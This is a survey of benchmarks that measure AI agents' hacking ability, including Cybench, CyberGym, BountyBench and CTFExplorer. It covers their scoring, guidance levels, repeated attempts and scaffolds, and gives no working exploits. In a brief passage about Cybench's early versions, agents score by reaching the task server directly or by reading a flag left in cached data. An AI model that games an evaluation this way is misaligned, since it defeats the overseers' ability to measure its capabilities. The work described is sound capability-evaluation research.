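# Benchmarks of AI hacking ability and the measurement of unguided scores over time

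## Capture-the-flag tests and how an AI agent takes one

Benchmarks of AI hacking ability are fixed sets of security tasks, scored by how many an AI system completes. Universities, AI companies and government institutes have run such tests since 2023 because a program that can break into computers unaided could lead to many more attacks, but could also help defenders find weak spots and repair them before attackers exploit them.

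The test-taker is usually an agent, a language model that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next. A language model by itself only produces text, so software around it, called a scaffold, passes its commands to the computer, returns the output and keeps a record of the attempt. The main measure in this field is the unguided score, the share of tasks that an agent solves without anyone telling it the intermediate steps.

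### Contests, puzzles and flags

Most of the tasks come from capture-the-flag contests, or CTFs, which human hackers hold for training and sport. The contests began at the DEF CON hacker convention in 1993, according to *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024), and universities, security companies, hobby clubs and governments now run them. In the format called Jeopardy, the organisers build a program, website or file with a deliberate weakness and hide a secret string of characters, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to reach it. A team that finds the flag submits it for points. In the other main format, attack-defence, each team protects its own machines while attacking everyone else's. AI benchmarks use Jeopardy puzzles, which stand alone and need no live opponent.

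The puzzles usually come in six kinds. In cryptography, the solver recovers a secret message or key by exploiting a flaw in how the encryption is used. Web puzzles require the solver to use a security hole in a site to reach data or functions that should be restricted. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. In forensics, the solver looks for evidence in a damaged file, a copy of a computer's memory or a recording of network traffic. Exploitation puzzles, which players call "pwn", require the solver to take control of a running program or system through an error in its software. A miscellaneous category covers everything else, from data analysis to mobile apps.

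The flag makes the format convenient for testing AI because a computer can check an answer instantly by comparing two strings. There may be many ways into a weak system, and an expert would need time to judge each one. In May 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2024), a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, tested five language models, whose names it withheld, on CTF puzzles and on more than 600 written questions in chemistry and biology. The puzzles could be graded by matching text, because a puzzle's flag is the same on every attempt. For the written answers, AISI used a second language model as grader. That model agreed with human graders about which answers were partly correct less well than the humans agreed with one another (0.52 against 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement).

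Shao and colleagues see a further advantage of CTF puzzles over multiple-choice exams, which were the usual way to test language models. To solve a puzzle, the model has to carry out a procedure rather than recognise the right answer on a list. They also point out that this kind of automatic check can serve as a training signal, since a model can attempt a puzzle repeatedly and learn from the attempts that produce the flag.

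### From school puzzles to professional ones

InterCode-CTF, created in 2023, was the first benchmark to cover the whole range of CTF skills. In *Language Agents as Hackers*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues built it from 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. Two of the researchers took six hours to rebuild the puzzles inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can do no damage. Each model had ten turns at a command line per puzzle. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, solved 40 of the 100. GPT-3.5 and several open models could not properly attempt the puzzles because they could not reliably write commands in a form the software could run.

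The puzzles were easy enough that the researchers themselves had solved them in three and a half minutes on average. GPT-4 found the flag within about four turns or not at all. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes until it ran out of turns. Yang and colleagues interpreted this as a lack of adaptability. That seems fair, since GPT-4 did not use its remaining turns to try a new approach, though a limit of ten turns leaves little room to change course.

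In June 2024 Shao and colleagues moved up to university-level puzzles, using 200 from CSAW, New York University's annual security contest. They started with 568 and kept those they could confirm still worked, because old puzzles often depend on old versions of other software. Each model had five tries at each puzzle and had to succeed only once. GPT-4 again did best, though its success rates in the six categories work out to only 10 of the 200 puzzles. Two open models, Mixtral and LLaMA, solved none.

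OpenAI and AISI built suites that outsiders cannot run. AISI's suite had 83 school-level puzzles from picoCTF, 12 university-level puzzles from CSAW, and 10 puzzles that its own experts wrote and kept private. The best of the five models AISI tested solved more than half of the school-level puzzles when given three attempts at each. The models solved some of the university-level reverse engineering puzzles but made no progress on the other university-level ones. They did about as well on the private puzzles as on the public ones, which AISI took as a sign that leaked solutions in the training data had not inflated the results.

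OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a larger suite of 172 puzzles at school, university and professional level. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each puzzle and up to 30 rounds of commands per attempt. It completed 19% of the school puzzles, none of the university ones and 1% of the professional ones. The school-level score at AISI was more than half, so the labels may be misleading. Either "high-school level" meant different things in the two suites or the two set-ups led the models to perform very differently, and the published figures don't show which. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that an in-house expert sorted the company's puzzles into levels by judgement. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting school-level results because the puzzles had become too easy to indicate anything about risk.

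Cybench, which a group at Stanford released in August 2024, was the first benchmark to make professional-level puzzles available for anyone to run. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took its 40 tasks from four contests: 17 from HackTheBox's Cyber Apocalypse, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from Glacier and 2 from HKCert, a government-run contest in Hong Kong. They favoured contests whose puzzles still ran and came with good written solutions.

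Zhang and colleagues also wanted recent tasks. Every task dates from 2022 or later, and nearly half became public after December 2023, after the training data for most of the tested models ended. Results on the New York University set had raised some concern, because Claude 3 beat the median human team in the 2022 final but scored nothing in either 2023 round, both held after its training data ended. Shao and colleagues attributed such swings to chance and the varying difficulty of the contests. Zhang and colleagues pointed to the dates, since a model that had read the published solutions to old puzzles would produce the same pattern.

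The three open benchmarks also differ in their mix of puzzles.

| Kind of puzzle | InterCode-CTF (school) | NYU CTF Bench (university) | Cybench (professional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 19 | 52 | 16 |
| Web | 2 | 19 | 8 |
| Reverse engineering | 27 | 51 | 6 |
| Forensics | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 39 | 2 |
| Miscellaneous or general skills | 33 | 24 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 40 |

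Cryptography makes up 40% of Cybench and 19% of InterCode-CTF, and it was the category that the models AISI tested in 2024 did worst on. Exploitation, perhaps the closest of the six categories to the popular idea of hacking, accounts for only two Cybench tasks. A Cybench score therefore depends heavily on mathematical puzzles. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points.

### One run of Cybench

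Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* identifies four parts that tests of this kind share: a sandboxed target, some information about that target, a set of tools and a grader. Cybench implements them as follows.

At the start of a run, the agent receives a task description with the goal (normally just to capture the flag), the address of any server it must attack, and a list of the supplied files. The surrounding prompt specifies how the model should format its replies and shows the flag's format, with asterisks in place of the unknown characters.

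The agent also gets starter files. It can open, change and run the local ones, but others are on one or more task servers, which it can reach only over a network, as an outside attacker would. In some tasks the agent gets a local copy of the program running on the server so that it can study the weakness. That copy contains a dummy flag, and the real one exists only on the server.

All this happens inside containers, which are isolated environments that behave like separate computers. The agent's container runs Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system for security work, and each task server has its own container. Separating them helps prevent the agent from scoring without solving the task. In an early version, the server shared the agent's environment, and the agent accessed the server directly instead of solving the puzzle. In another case, the set-up process had left the flag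 in cached data, where the agent found it. Zhang and colleagues fixed both problems after reviewing the runs by hand.

Cybench also guards against puzzles that have broken since their contests, which every model would fail regardless of ability. Each task includes a script that reproduces the known solution as far as a script can, and an automatic check compares the flag it prints with the correct one. For tasks with a server, a second check confirms that the server is running and responding.

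With everything in place, the agent begins a loop of acting, executing and updating. Zhang and colleagues write it as three equations, in which *t* numbers the steps. In the first, the model reads its memory *m* and produces a response *r*, which contains one action *a*:

$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$$

The scaffold then carries out that action in the environment *s*, meaning the containers and everything in them. The environment changes, and an observation *o* comes back, usually the text that the command printed:

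$$s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Last, the scaffold adds the response and the observation to the memory that the model will read at the next step:

$$m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

A file that the agent creates at step 2 is still on the disk at step 10, but the model's memory holds only the opening prompt and the last three pairs of response and observation. At step 10, the memory contains the prompt and steps 7, 8 and 9. Information from step 4 is lost unless the model repeated it in its replies at those later steps.

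The layout of those replies helps it do so. Each reply has five fields: a reflection that interprets the last observation, a plan with its current status, a thought about what to do now, a log of the commands so far, and the action. The prompt includes an instruction to repeat the plan at every step if nothing has changed, so the plan and the log can serve as notes on steps that are no longer in the three-step window.

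One forensics task, whose flag was split into pieces, shows how the extra fields can help. An agent built on GPT-4o found one piece, noted in its reflection that this looked like part of a flag, and kept searching until it had the whole flag. Zhang and colleagues then ran a version that wrote down only actions, and it submitted the fragment as its answer in all three attempts.

An action is either a command or an answer. A command goes to the Kali Linux machine exactly as the model wrote it. An answer goes to the evaluator, a small program that compares it with the correct flag, and ends the run whether it is right or wrong. Earlier software by Shao and colleagues was more lenient and gave the model a tool for checking flags. The Cybench evaluator also scans the output of every command, and if the correct flag appears there, the run counts as a success even if the agent never submits it.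 Each run scores 1 or 0, with no credit for part of a flag.

An unguided run lasts at most 15 steps. In the main experiment of 2024, each model had one attempt at each task and could read up to 6,000 tokens and write up to 2,000 at every step, for a maximum of 120,000 tokens per run. A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it replies, often returned nothing under the 2,000-token limit, so Zhang and colleagues raised it to 32,768 for that model alone. Cybench also has a second mode, in which the agent answers intermediate questions on the way to the flag.

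### Human solving time as a measure of difficulty

A count of solved puzzles means little without some idea of how hard they were. Contest organisers rate difficulty with points, which range from 1 to 500 at CSAW. But they assign the points beforehand using their own judgement, so a 500-point puzzle in one contest may be harder or easier than a 500-point puzzle in another. OpenAI's three difficulty levels depend on similar judgements.

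Zhang and colleagues instead used contest records to find each task's first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original contest. Teams have good reason to hurry, since the first to solve a task gains some prestige and may also earn extra points or a prize. First solve times in Cybench range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a factor of 747, and the tasks are spread fairly evenly across that range when time is counted in doublings rather than minutes. First solve times also help compare Cybench with older benchmarks. A task with the highest difficulty rating in the New York University set was comparable to a Cybench task with a first solve time of 45 minutes, while the hardest Cybench task took the fastest human team 33 times as long.

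The times are less exact than they look. HackTheBox published no first solve times, so the researchers took the fastest time for each puzzle from the records of the eight teams that had finished every puzzle. Another team may have solved a particular puzzle faster, so these figures are upper limits. SekaiCTF and Glacier announced each first solve automatically, which makes their times more reliable. The researchers estimated the two HKCert times, 32 and 52 minutes, from messages in the organisers' chat channel.

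Each first solve time is measured from when the puzzle opened, or when the researchers think it opened, rather than from when the team started working on it. It includes any time the team spent on other puzzles first, so a time of nearly 25 hours does not mean 25 hours of work. The number of teams also varied, from about 500 at HKCert to almost 4,500 at HackTheBox. First solve time is useful for telling a ten-minute puzzle from a ten-hour one, but it is too imprecise to show whether a 50-minute puzzle is harder than a 40-minute one.

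First solve time was a precise enough measure of difficulty for the models of 2024. Zhang and colleagues tested eight, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Of the tasks that people had first solved within 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one model. No model solved any of the tasks above 11 minutes unguided. This limit did not change when the researchers gave the two strongest models three attempts at each task and tried other scaffolds, including one with web search. The harder tasks seemed to require insights that take experts time to reach, and on the hardest, no model found the flag even with a pointer to the right technique. Because first solve time is a good guide to difficulty for models, Cybench's public leaderboard lists, beside each model's scores, the longest first solve time among the tasks it has solved.

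Models have since gone far beyond the 11-minute line. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, November 2025) reports on entering OpenAI's GPT-5 in live contests against leading human teams. In one of the hardest events of 2025, GPT-5 finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and one place behind the team ranked third in the world. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) covers the institute's own expert-level puzzles. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each.

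## Guided and unguided settings

An unguided run earns no partial credit, so an agent that fails at the last command scores the same as one that never opened the right file. In 2024 most runs scored 0. To give partial credit, Zhang and colleagues split each of Cybench's 40 tasks into intermediate questions that lead towards the flag, then ran every model a second time with those questions. But the questions also help the agent, so the new scores do not measure the same thing as unguided ones.

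### Cybench's three measures

In subtask mode, the agent receives two to seven questions, one after another, each with a short answer that a program can check. The last question is always "What is the flag?", so the goal is the same as in unguided mode.

Zhang and colleagues calculate one measure from the unguided runs and two from the subtask runs:

- The **unguided score** is the share of tasks in which the agent finds the flag with no questions to lead it.
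- The **subtask-guided score** is the share of tasks in which the agent answers the last question correctly in subtask mode. Its earlier answers do not count.
- The **subtask score** gives each task a fraction, the number of questions the agent answered correctly divided by the number of questions in the task.

For a task with $n$ questions, let $c_j$ be 1 if the agent answers question $j$ correctly and 0 if it does not. Then

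$$\text{subtask-guided} = c_n, \qquad \text{subtask} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

The unguided result comes from a different run, so it does not appear in either formula.

One web puzzle, about a login page protected by one-time passwords, has five questions. GPT-4o answered all but the second correctly, including the one about the flag, so its subtask-guided result is 1 and its subtask result is 4/5. Neither number shows whether GPT-4o could have found the flag without guidance. It failed its unguided run on the same puzzle, so its unguided result is 0.

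The puzzle also shows that a question can give away the answer to an earlier one. GPT-4o answered incorrectly when asked which file contained the main weakness. The next question named that file and asked about the faulty code inside it. An unguided agent would not have had this chance to recover.

### The 2024 results

Zhang and colleagues gave eight models one attempt at every task in each mode. The last two columns show the longest first solve time among the tasks each model solved.

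| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask score | Longest first solve time, unguided | Longest first solve time, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% | 11 min | 11 min |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% | 11 min | 52 min |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% | 11 min | 11 min |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% | 11 min | 11 min |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 9 min | 11 min |
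| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% | 9 min | 7 min |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% | 9 min | 6 min |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% | 9 min | 11 min |

The questions made little difference to the number of flags. Across 320 runs in each mode, the eight models found 31 flags unguided and 35 guided. GPT-4o went from five tasks to seven and Llama 3.1 405B from three to six, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from seven to six and o1-preview stayed at four. The only guided success on a task with a human solve time above 11 minutes was GPT-4o's on the login puzzle, which has a human solve time of about 52 minutes. The comparison with human times is rough because the human teams did not have the questions.

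The subtask score separates the models much more clearly. Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral and Gemini all solved three tasks unguided, but their subtask scores range from 11.7% to 20.5%. The same four models still lead on both measures.

The guided and unguided settings ranked different models first. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest subtask score but solved only four tasks unguided. It answered at least one question correctly on 36 of the 40 tasks but rarely reached the flag. Part of its lead came from answering more often. It submitted answers to 78% of the questions and was right 60% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet submitted answers to only 63% but was right 69% of the time. GPT-4o left about half the questions unanswered, which explains its low subtask score better than any lack of accuracy. The higher token limit for o1-preview may also have helped it finish within the allowed steps.

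### How guidance can lower a score

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the help of subtasks, which seems odd. It failed two tasks that it had solved unguided, one in cryptography and one in forensics. It also solved one that it had failed unguided, a forensics task whose flag was split into pieces. On the cryptography task, it answered four of the six subtask questions correctly but still missed the flag.

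The rules of subtask mode may partly explain this. An unguided agent can divide its 15 steps as it likes, but a guided agent gets five steps for each question and cannot carry unused steps forward. The guided agent may therefore have more steps in total but fewer for the part that needs them. If the final attack takes eight commands to get right, an unguided agent can use eight steps on it, while a guided agent must have done some of the work during earlier questions.

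The agent also has only one submission per question. If it misunderstands the puzzle early on, it submits a wrong answer, moves to the next question and may keep working from the same mistake. The questions follow one particular solution, so an agent with a different idea has to spend steps answering questions about a route it would not have chosen.

Chance is probably a larger part of the explanation. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three attempts at each task and kept the best result, it scored 17.5% in both modes. They tested Claude and GPT-4o this way with four scaffolds, and the guided score was at least as high as the unguided score in all eight combinations. With a scaffold that kept an interactive terminal session open, the questions raised Claude's score from 20% to 27.5%.

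Limited memory is unlikely to explain Claude's drop. The agent's memory held only three steps, so it might lose useful findings between questions. Zhang and colleagues removed that limit and gave each model a single attempt, and Claude's score still fell with guidance, from 15% to 10%. GPT-4o solved two more tasks with guidance, as it had in the main experiment and in the three-attempt runs with the same scaffold. GPT-4o's gain therefore looks real, while Claude's drop appears only when it has one attempt.

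### Why researchers moved towards unguided scores

Subtasks made sense in 2024 because the models failed so often. No model solved 32 of the 40 tasks unguided, so unguided scores on those tasks could not be used to rank the models. Subtask scores were above zero in 58.8% of model-task pairs, compared with about 10% for unguided scores. Zhang and colleagues also wanted to measure how much guiding questions help an agent, which requires running both modes.

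This advantage shrinks as models improve. Once models solve a fair share of the tasks alone, unguided scores are enough to tell them apart. Guided scores are also likely to reach their ceiling first, since the questions make the tasks easier, and they then no longer distinguish good models from very good ones.

Unguided scores are also easier to relate to the risk that prompted the tests. Only someone who has already solved a puzzle can write the questions that lead to its flag, so a person who wants an agent to break into an unfamiliar system has no such questions to give it. High guided scores could mean that a model can help an expert who already knows the solution, but they are weaker evidence that it can work without such an expert.

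### Degrees of guidance

Even an unguided Cybench agent is told that the target has a weakness, where the target is, which files matter and what the flag looks like. Newer benchmarks vary this sort of information, and they use real software as well as contest puzzles.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws from 188 widely used software projects. Google's automated testing service found the flaws, and the projects have since repaired them. The agent must write an input that triggers a given flaw. It succeeds if the input crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one. The benchmark has four levels, which differ in how much information the agent receives.

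| CyberGym level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The program's code from before the repair |
| 1 | The same code and a written description of the flaw |
| 2 | Everything in level 1 and a record of where in the code the crash occurs |
| 3 | Everything in level 2, the repair itself and the repaired code |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, running in a general-purpose coding scaffold, triggered 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. The median description is only 24 words, but it usually includes the type of flaw, its cause and roughly where to look. The extra information at levels 2 and 3 raised the success rate much further.

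Level 1 is CyberGym's main setting. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest level 1 score on the full set, 17.9%, with its extended reasoning switched off. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 flaws when it reasoned at length. Wang and colleagues also use level 1 for their public leaderboard, where a flaw counts as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. The setting matters when comparing CyberGym scores with unguided Cybench scores, because the CyberGym agent has read a description of the flaw.

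The level 0 score also understates an agent's ability to find flaws, because it counts only the flaw the researchers had in mind. An agent gets no credit for finding a different flaw that is still present after the repair. To see what agents could find without a description, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the latest code of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found 7 confirmed, previously unreported flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. An agent with a score in the low single digits can still be useful to an attacker who doesn't care which flaw it finds.

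CyberGym's hints also have counterparts outside the test. Level 1 resembles a public report of a security flaw, which often describes the flaw but doesn't include a working attack. Level 3 resembles the situation after a company publishes a fix, when attackers can study it to learn what was wrong before all customers have installed it. In these cases a guided score may be more realistic than an unguided one. Cybench's questions have no such counterpart, because real attackers aren't given a list of questions that leads them through a break-in.

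The same scheme works for larger targets. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests agents on websites and simulated networks. An agent attacking a network may receive only the entry point's address. At the next level it also gets a map of the network, and at the level with the most help it gets named flaws and hints.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) varies how much the agent is told about real software flaws. It rebuilds 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws, for which companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 each. With no information, the agent must find a flaw in the system and write a working attack on it. In the second setting, it learns the general type of weakness, taken from a standard catalogue. In the third, it also gets the title of the original report. In the fourth, it gets the entire report and must exploit that specific flaw.

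Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. They succeeded on 0% to 12.5% of the flaws with no information, and on 32.5% to 67.5% with the full report. OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, running the model o3, ranked first with no information, at 12.5%, but fourth with the full report, at 47.5%. An agent built on GPT-4.1 found none of the flaws by itself but exploited 55% of them when given the reports. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are partly different skills, and a guided test mostly measures exploitation.

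The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of information, because the conditions for success also change. An agent given no information can succeed by attacking any of a system's listed flaws, whereas an agent given the full report must achieve one specified result.

In an intermediate setting, the agents are told the type of weakness. The eight agents together found flaws worth $18,705 with this hint and $9,700 with no information. Two of the eight earned less with the hint, though a single expensive flaw can change an agent's total a great deal. Zhang, Ji and colleagues point out that the catalogue of weakness types has fewer than 1,000 entries. An agent without the hint could try the types one by one, at much greater cost. The distinction between guided and unguided work therefore depends partly on how much computing someone is willing to pay for.

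BountyBench also predicts which settings will best separate agents as they improve. In 2025 the full-report setting did so best, because many agents tied near zero when they had no information. As agents improve, scores with the full report will bunch near the top, and the settings with less information will become the useful ones. The same shift led from subtask scores to unguided scores in Cybench, but BountyBench's design allows for it.

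### When nobody points to the target

In all these tests except some of the *AgentCyberRange* settings, someone has already chosen the program or puzzle for the agent to attack. Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) removed that help too in *CTFExplorer* by putting 40 vulnerable web services on one machine without telling the agents what the services were or where to find them. An agent had to scan the machine, decide what was worth attacking and notice when an approach was not working. The services came from contest puzzles, including some from the New York University set and from contests that Cybench also uses.

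Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 11 correct flags out of 40, or 27.5%. It also submitted 2 wrong flags. DeepSeek V4 Pro found 8 flags and GPT-5.2 found 7, both without errors. Claude Opus 4.5 found 7 and submitted 1 wrong flag, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3.5 found 5 each. Two extra challenges hid a second service behind the first, so an agent had to break into the first to see the second. No model found more than 2 of the 5 flags in these two challenges.

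These numbers measure the ability to choose targets less than the design might suggest. The agents' shared software first scans the machine and lists the open entry points. It then sends a small team of agents to each one, and each team has its own limits on steps and cost. Four of the six models worked through all 40 entry points this way. Each team is much like an unguided agent with a single puzzle, since the software has already decided where it should look.

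The main comparison also has no matching run that presents the 40 services one at a time. Gemini's 27.5% could therefore be low because the targets were hard to find or because the puzzles were hard to solve. Measuring how much naming the target matters would require runs with and without the target named, just as Cybench has runs with and without its questions.

### Partial credit without hints

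In Cybench, agents earn partial credit by answering questions that also give them hints. Evaluators could measure partial progress without helping the agent by letting it work alone and grading the record of its attempt afterwards.

Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* with a benchmark called DeepRed. They chose ten easy to moderate challenges, each a complete virtual machine to break into. For each challenge, they used published solutions to write a list of checkpoints, which are observable achievements such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold on the machine. The agent is given the target's address and the flag's format, but not the checkpoints. Its score is the share of checkpoints it reaches.

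Ten models attempted each challenge three times, with up to 60 steps per run. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, reaching an average of 35% of the checkpoints, with its three runs ranging from 29% to 44%. Four other models scored between 20% and 22%, and the weakest scored 5%. In preliminary testing, no agent had captured the final flag of any of the ten challenges. All-or-nothing scoring would have given all of those agents zero, even though some clearly got further than others.

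The low scores do not show how well the best AI models of 2026 would do. To control costs, Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded every model priced above $5 per million tokens read or $10 per million written, which ruled out some of the strongest. They also chose challenges because current agents could make measurable progress on them.

The records show where these agents failed. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, then tended to lose their way. Some repeated failing commands or started again from scratch. Others got into the machine as an ordinary user and searched for the flag without trying to gain the administrator access they needed. A researcher who wants to improve an agent, or to know what stops it, can learn much more from these records than from scores of zero.

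Partial credit may also give earlier warning of progress. Suppose a puzzle takes five steps and an agent completes each with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it finds the flag is

$$P(\text{flag}) = p^5$$

An agent that completes half of all steps ($p = 0.5$) finds the flag only 3% of the time. At $p = 0.8$ it succeeds 33% of the time, and at $p = 0.9$, 59%. As agents steadily improve at the steps, the unguided score stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly, so counting only captured flags misses most of the early improvement.

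However, real steps differ in difficulty, which weakens the case. Scanning a machine for open services is much easier than gaining full control of it, but each may count as one checkpoint. An agent that scores 35% may have completed only the easiest third of the steps, which would leave it less than a third of the way to a successful attack. The results for o1-preview in Cybench fit this pattern. It gave correct answers on 36 tasks but found the flag on only four of them.

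The score also depends on who writes the list. If one person records the early search as three checkpoints and another records it as one, the same run earns different scores. If a published solution leaves out steps or describes only one of several routes, an agent that finds a better route could lose credit. Al-Kaswan and colleagues did not see this happen when they checked runs by hand, but all ten of their challenges have a single known route. The risk is greater for complicated systems with many ways in.

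Then someone has to judge whether the agent reached each checkpoint. People who graded the runs by hand agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, but at first they needed several hours per run. Al-Kaswan and colleagues therefore had one language model summarise each run and another grade the summary. The best pair of models agreed with the human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.72. When a version of xAI's Grok wrote the summaries, agreement fell below zero, worse than chance, whichever model did the grading. The summaries mattered so much because a grader cannot give credit for evidence they leave out.

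*CTFExplorer* has a related weakness because its agents label their own findings, on a five-level scale from identifying a service to demonstrating damage. GPT-5.2 reached the top level on more services than most of the other models but captured only seven flags. Rani and colleagues interpret the high levels as stronger exploitation, but since the agent chooses the label, they may also reflect a model that describes its results more confidently. A separate grader compares each run with the published solution and marks every stage of the attack as covered, partly covered or not covered. This is better evidence, but it again depends on the solution and the grader.

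Scoring a captured flag requires none of this judgement, and the result is hard to dispute. This is a strong reason to use the unguided score when claiming publicly that one model is more capable than another, or that a model has become dangerous. The case for partial credit is strongest when nearly every run fails, because the number of captured flags then provides almost no information. This is still true of some long attacks against simulated networks, where testers count the steps an agent completes.

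## Attempts, budgets, tools and refusals

An unguided score depends on how many attempts the agent had, what software it worked with, how much it could spend and whether the model refused to take part. Any of these can change a score as much as a new model does. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on Cybench at 76.5%. A month later, Anthropic's system card (a company's report on a model's abilities and risks) for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, put Sonnet 4.5's rate at 60%. The rates differ because the October figure counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, while the November figure is the average result of a single attempt.

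### Repeated attempts

Testers describe repetition with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All $k$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its tasks. You can't calculate it from the average single-attempt score, because two models with the same average can gain very different amounts from repeated attempts.

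A model with a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt scores 50% with one attempt and $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%, with ten. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% with either one attempt or ten.

Sonnet 4.5 is somewhere between the two. If it had a 60% chance on every task, ten attempts would have solved practically all of them. It reached only 76.5%, so there must have been a sizeable group of tasks it almost never solved. The two figures come from slightly different sets, of 37 and 39 tasks, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

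In practice testers don't know $p$ and must estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, a standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A task that the agent solves in only one of 30 runs adds 1/30 of a point to the pass@1 total, 1/3 of a point to the pass@10 total and a full point to the pass@30 total. A task that the agent solves in all 30 runs also adds one point to the pass@30 total.

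The effect is also large on CyberGym, the benchmark of real software flaws. Under the public leaderboard's limit of $2 per flaw, Sonnet 4.5 triggered 28.9% of the flaws with one attempt each. When Anthropic removed the limit and allowed 30 attempts, the model triggered 66.7%. Most of the gain probably came from the extra attempts rather than from removing the limit, because thirty attempts cost about $45, an average of $1.50 each, which is below the old limit.

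Anthropic argues that allowing many attempts better represents a motivated attacker, who can keep trying and can spend more than $2. That seems right when a failed attempt has few consequences, but on a monitored system it may alert the defenders and prevent further attempts. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic also pointed out that success after many tries may not directly help novices, who need the model to do everything, but could still be useful to experts.

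Unequal numbers of attempts don't always make a comparison invalid. Sonnet 4.5 did better on Cybench with one attempt per task than the older Claude Opus 4.1 did with ten. Since Sonnet 4.5 had fewer attempts, giving both models the same number would only have widened its lead.

### Scaffolds and tools

The same model can also score differently when the software around it, called a scaffold, changes. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o with four scaffolds: their standard one, one that asks the model only for commands, one with an interactive terminal and one with web search. Each model had three attempts at each of the 40 Cybench tasks, and the best attempt counted.

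| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unguided | GPT-4o, unguided |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% (7 tasks) | 17.5% (7 tasks) |
| Commands only | 15.0% (6 tasks) | 12.5% (5 tasks) |
| Interactive terminal | 20.0% (8 tasks) | 10.0% (4 tasks) |
| Web search | 20.0% (8 tasks) | 15.0% (6 tasks) |

With the standard scaffold, the two models tie. With the interactive terminal, Claude solves twice as many tasks as GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a richer terminal lets a model do more but is also harder to handle, so it helps some models and hinders others. Claude gained only one task, which is thin evidence that the terminal helps. GPT-4o's loss of three tasks is harder to attribute to chance. The tie also depends on the number of attempts. With the same scaffold and a single attempt, Claude had led by seven tasks to five.

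In a larger comparison published in May 2026, *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues ran one model, alias2-mini, with five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that developed the model. They chose a model of middling ability because a leading one would have solved the easier tasks with any scaffold and hidden the differences between scaffolds.

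| Scaffold | Tasks solved, of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 15 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding tool | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI, a small scaffold written for the study | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI, an older security scaffold | 7 | $727 |

The best scaffolds solved more than twice as many tasks as the worst. Part of this gap is due to different turn limits rather than design. CAI stops after 100 turns and GCAI after 300, though every scaffold had the same time limit on a given task. The ranking also doesn't show which tasks each scaffold solved. GCAI solved one task in one and a half minutes and another in three and a half, while Claude Code and Codex ran out of time on both, after 30 minutes on the first and two hours on the second. GCAI may have had an advantage here, because an automated process had rewritten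 it repeatedly and kept the versions that did better on Cybench tasks.

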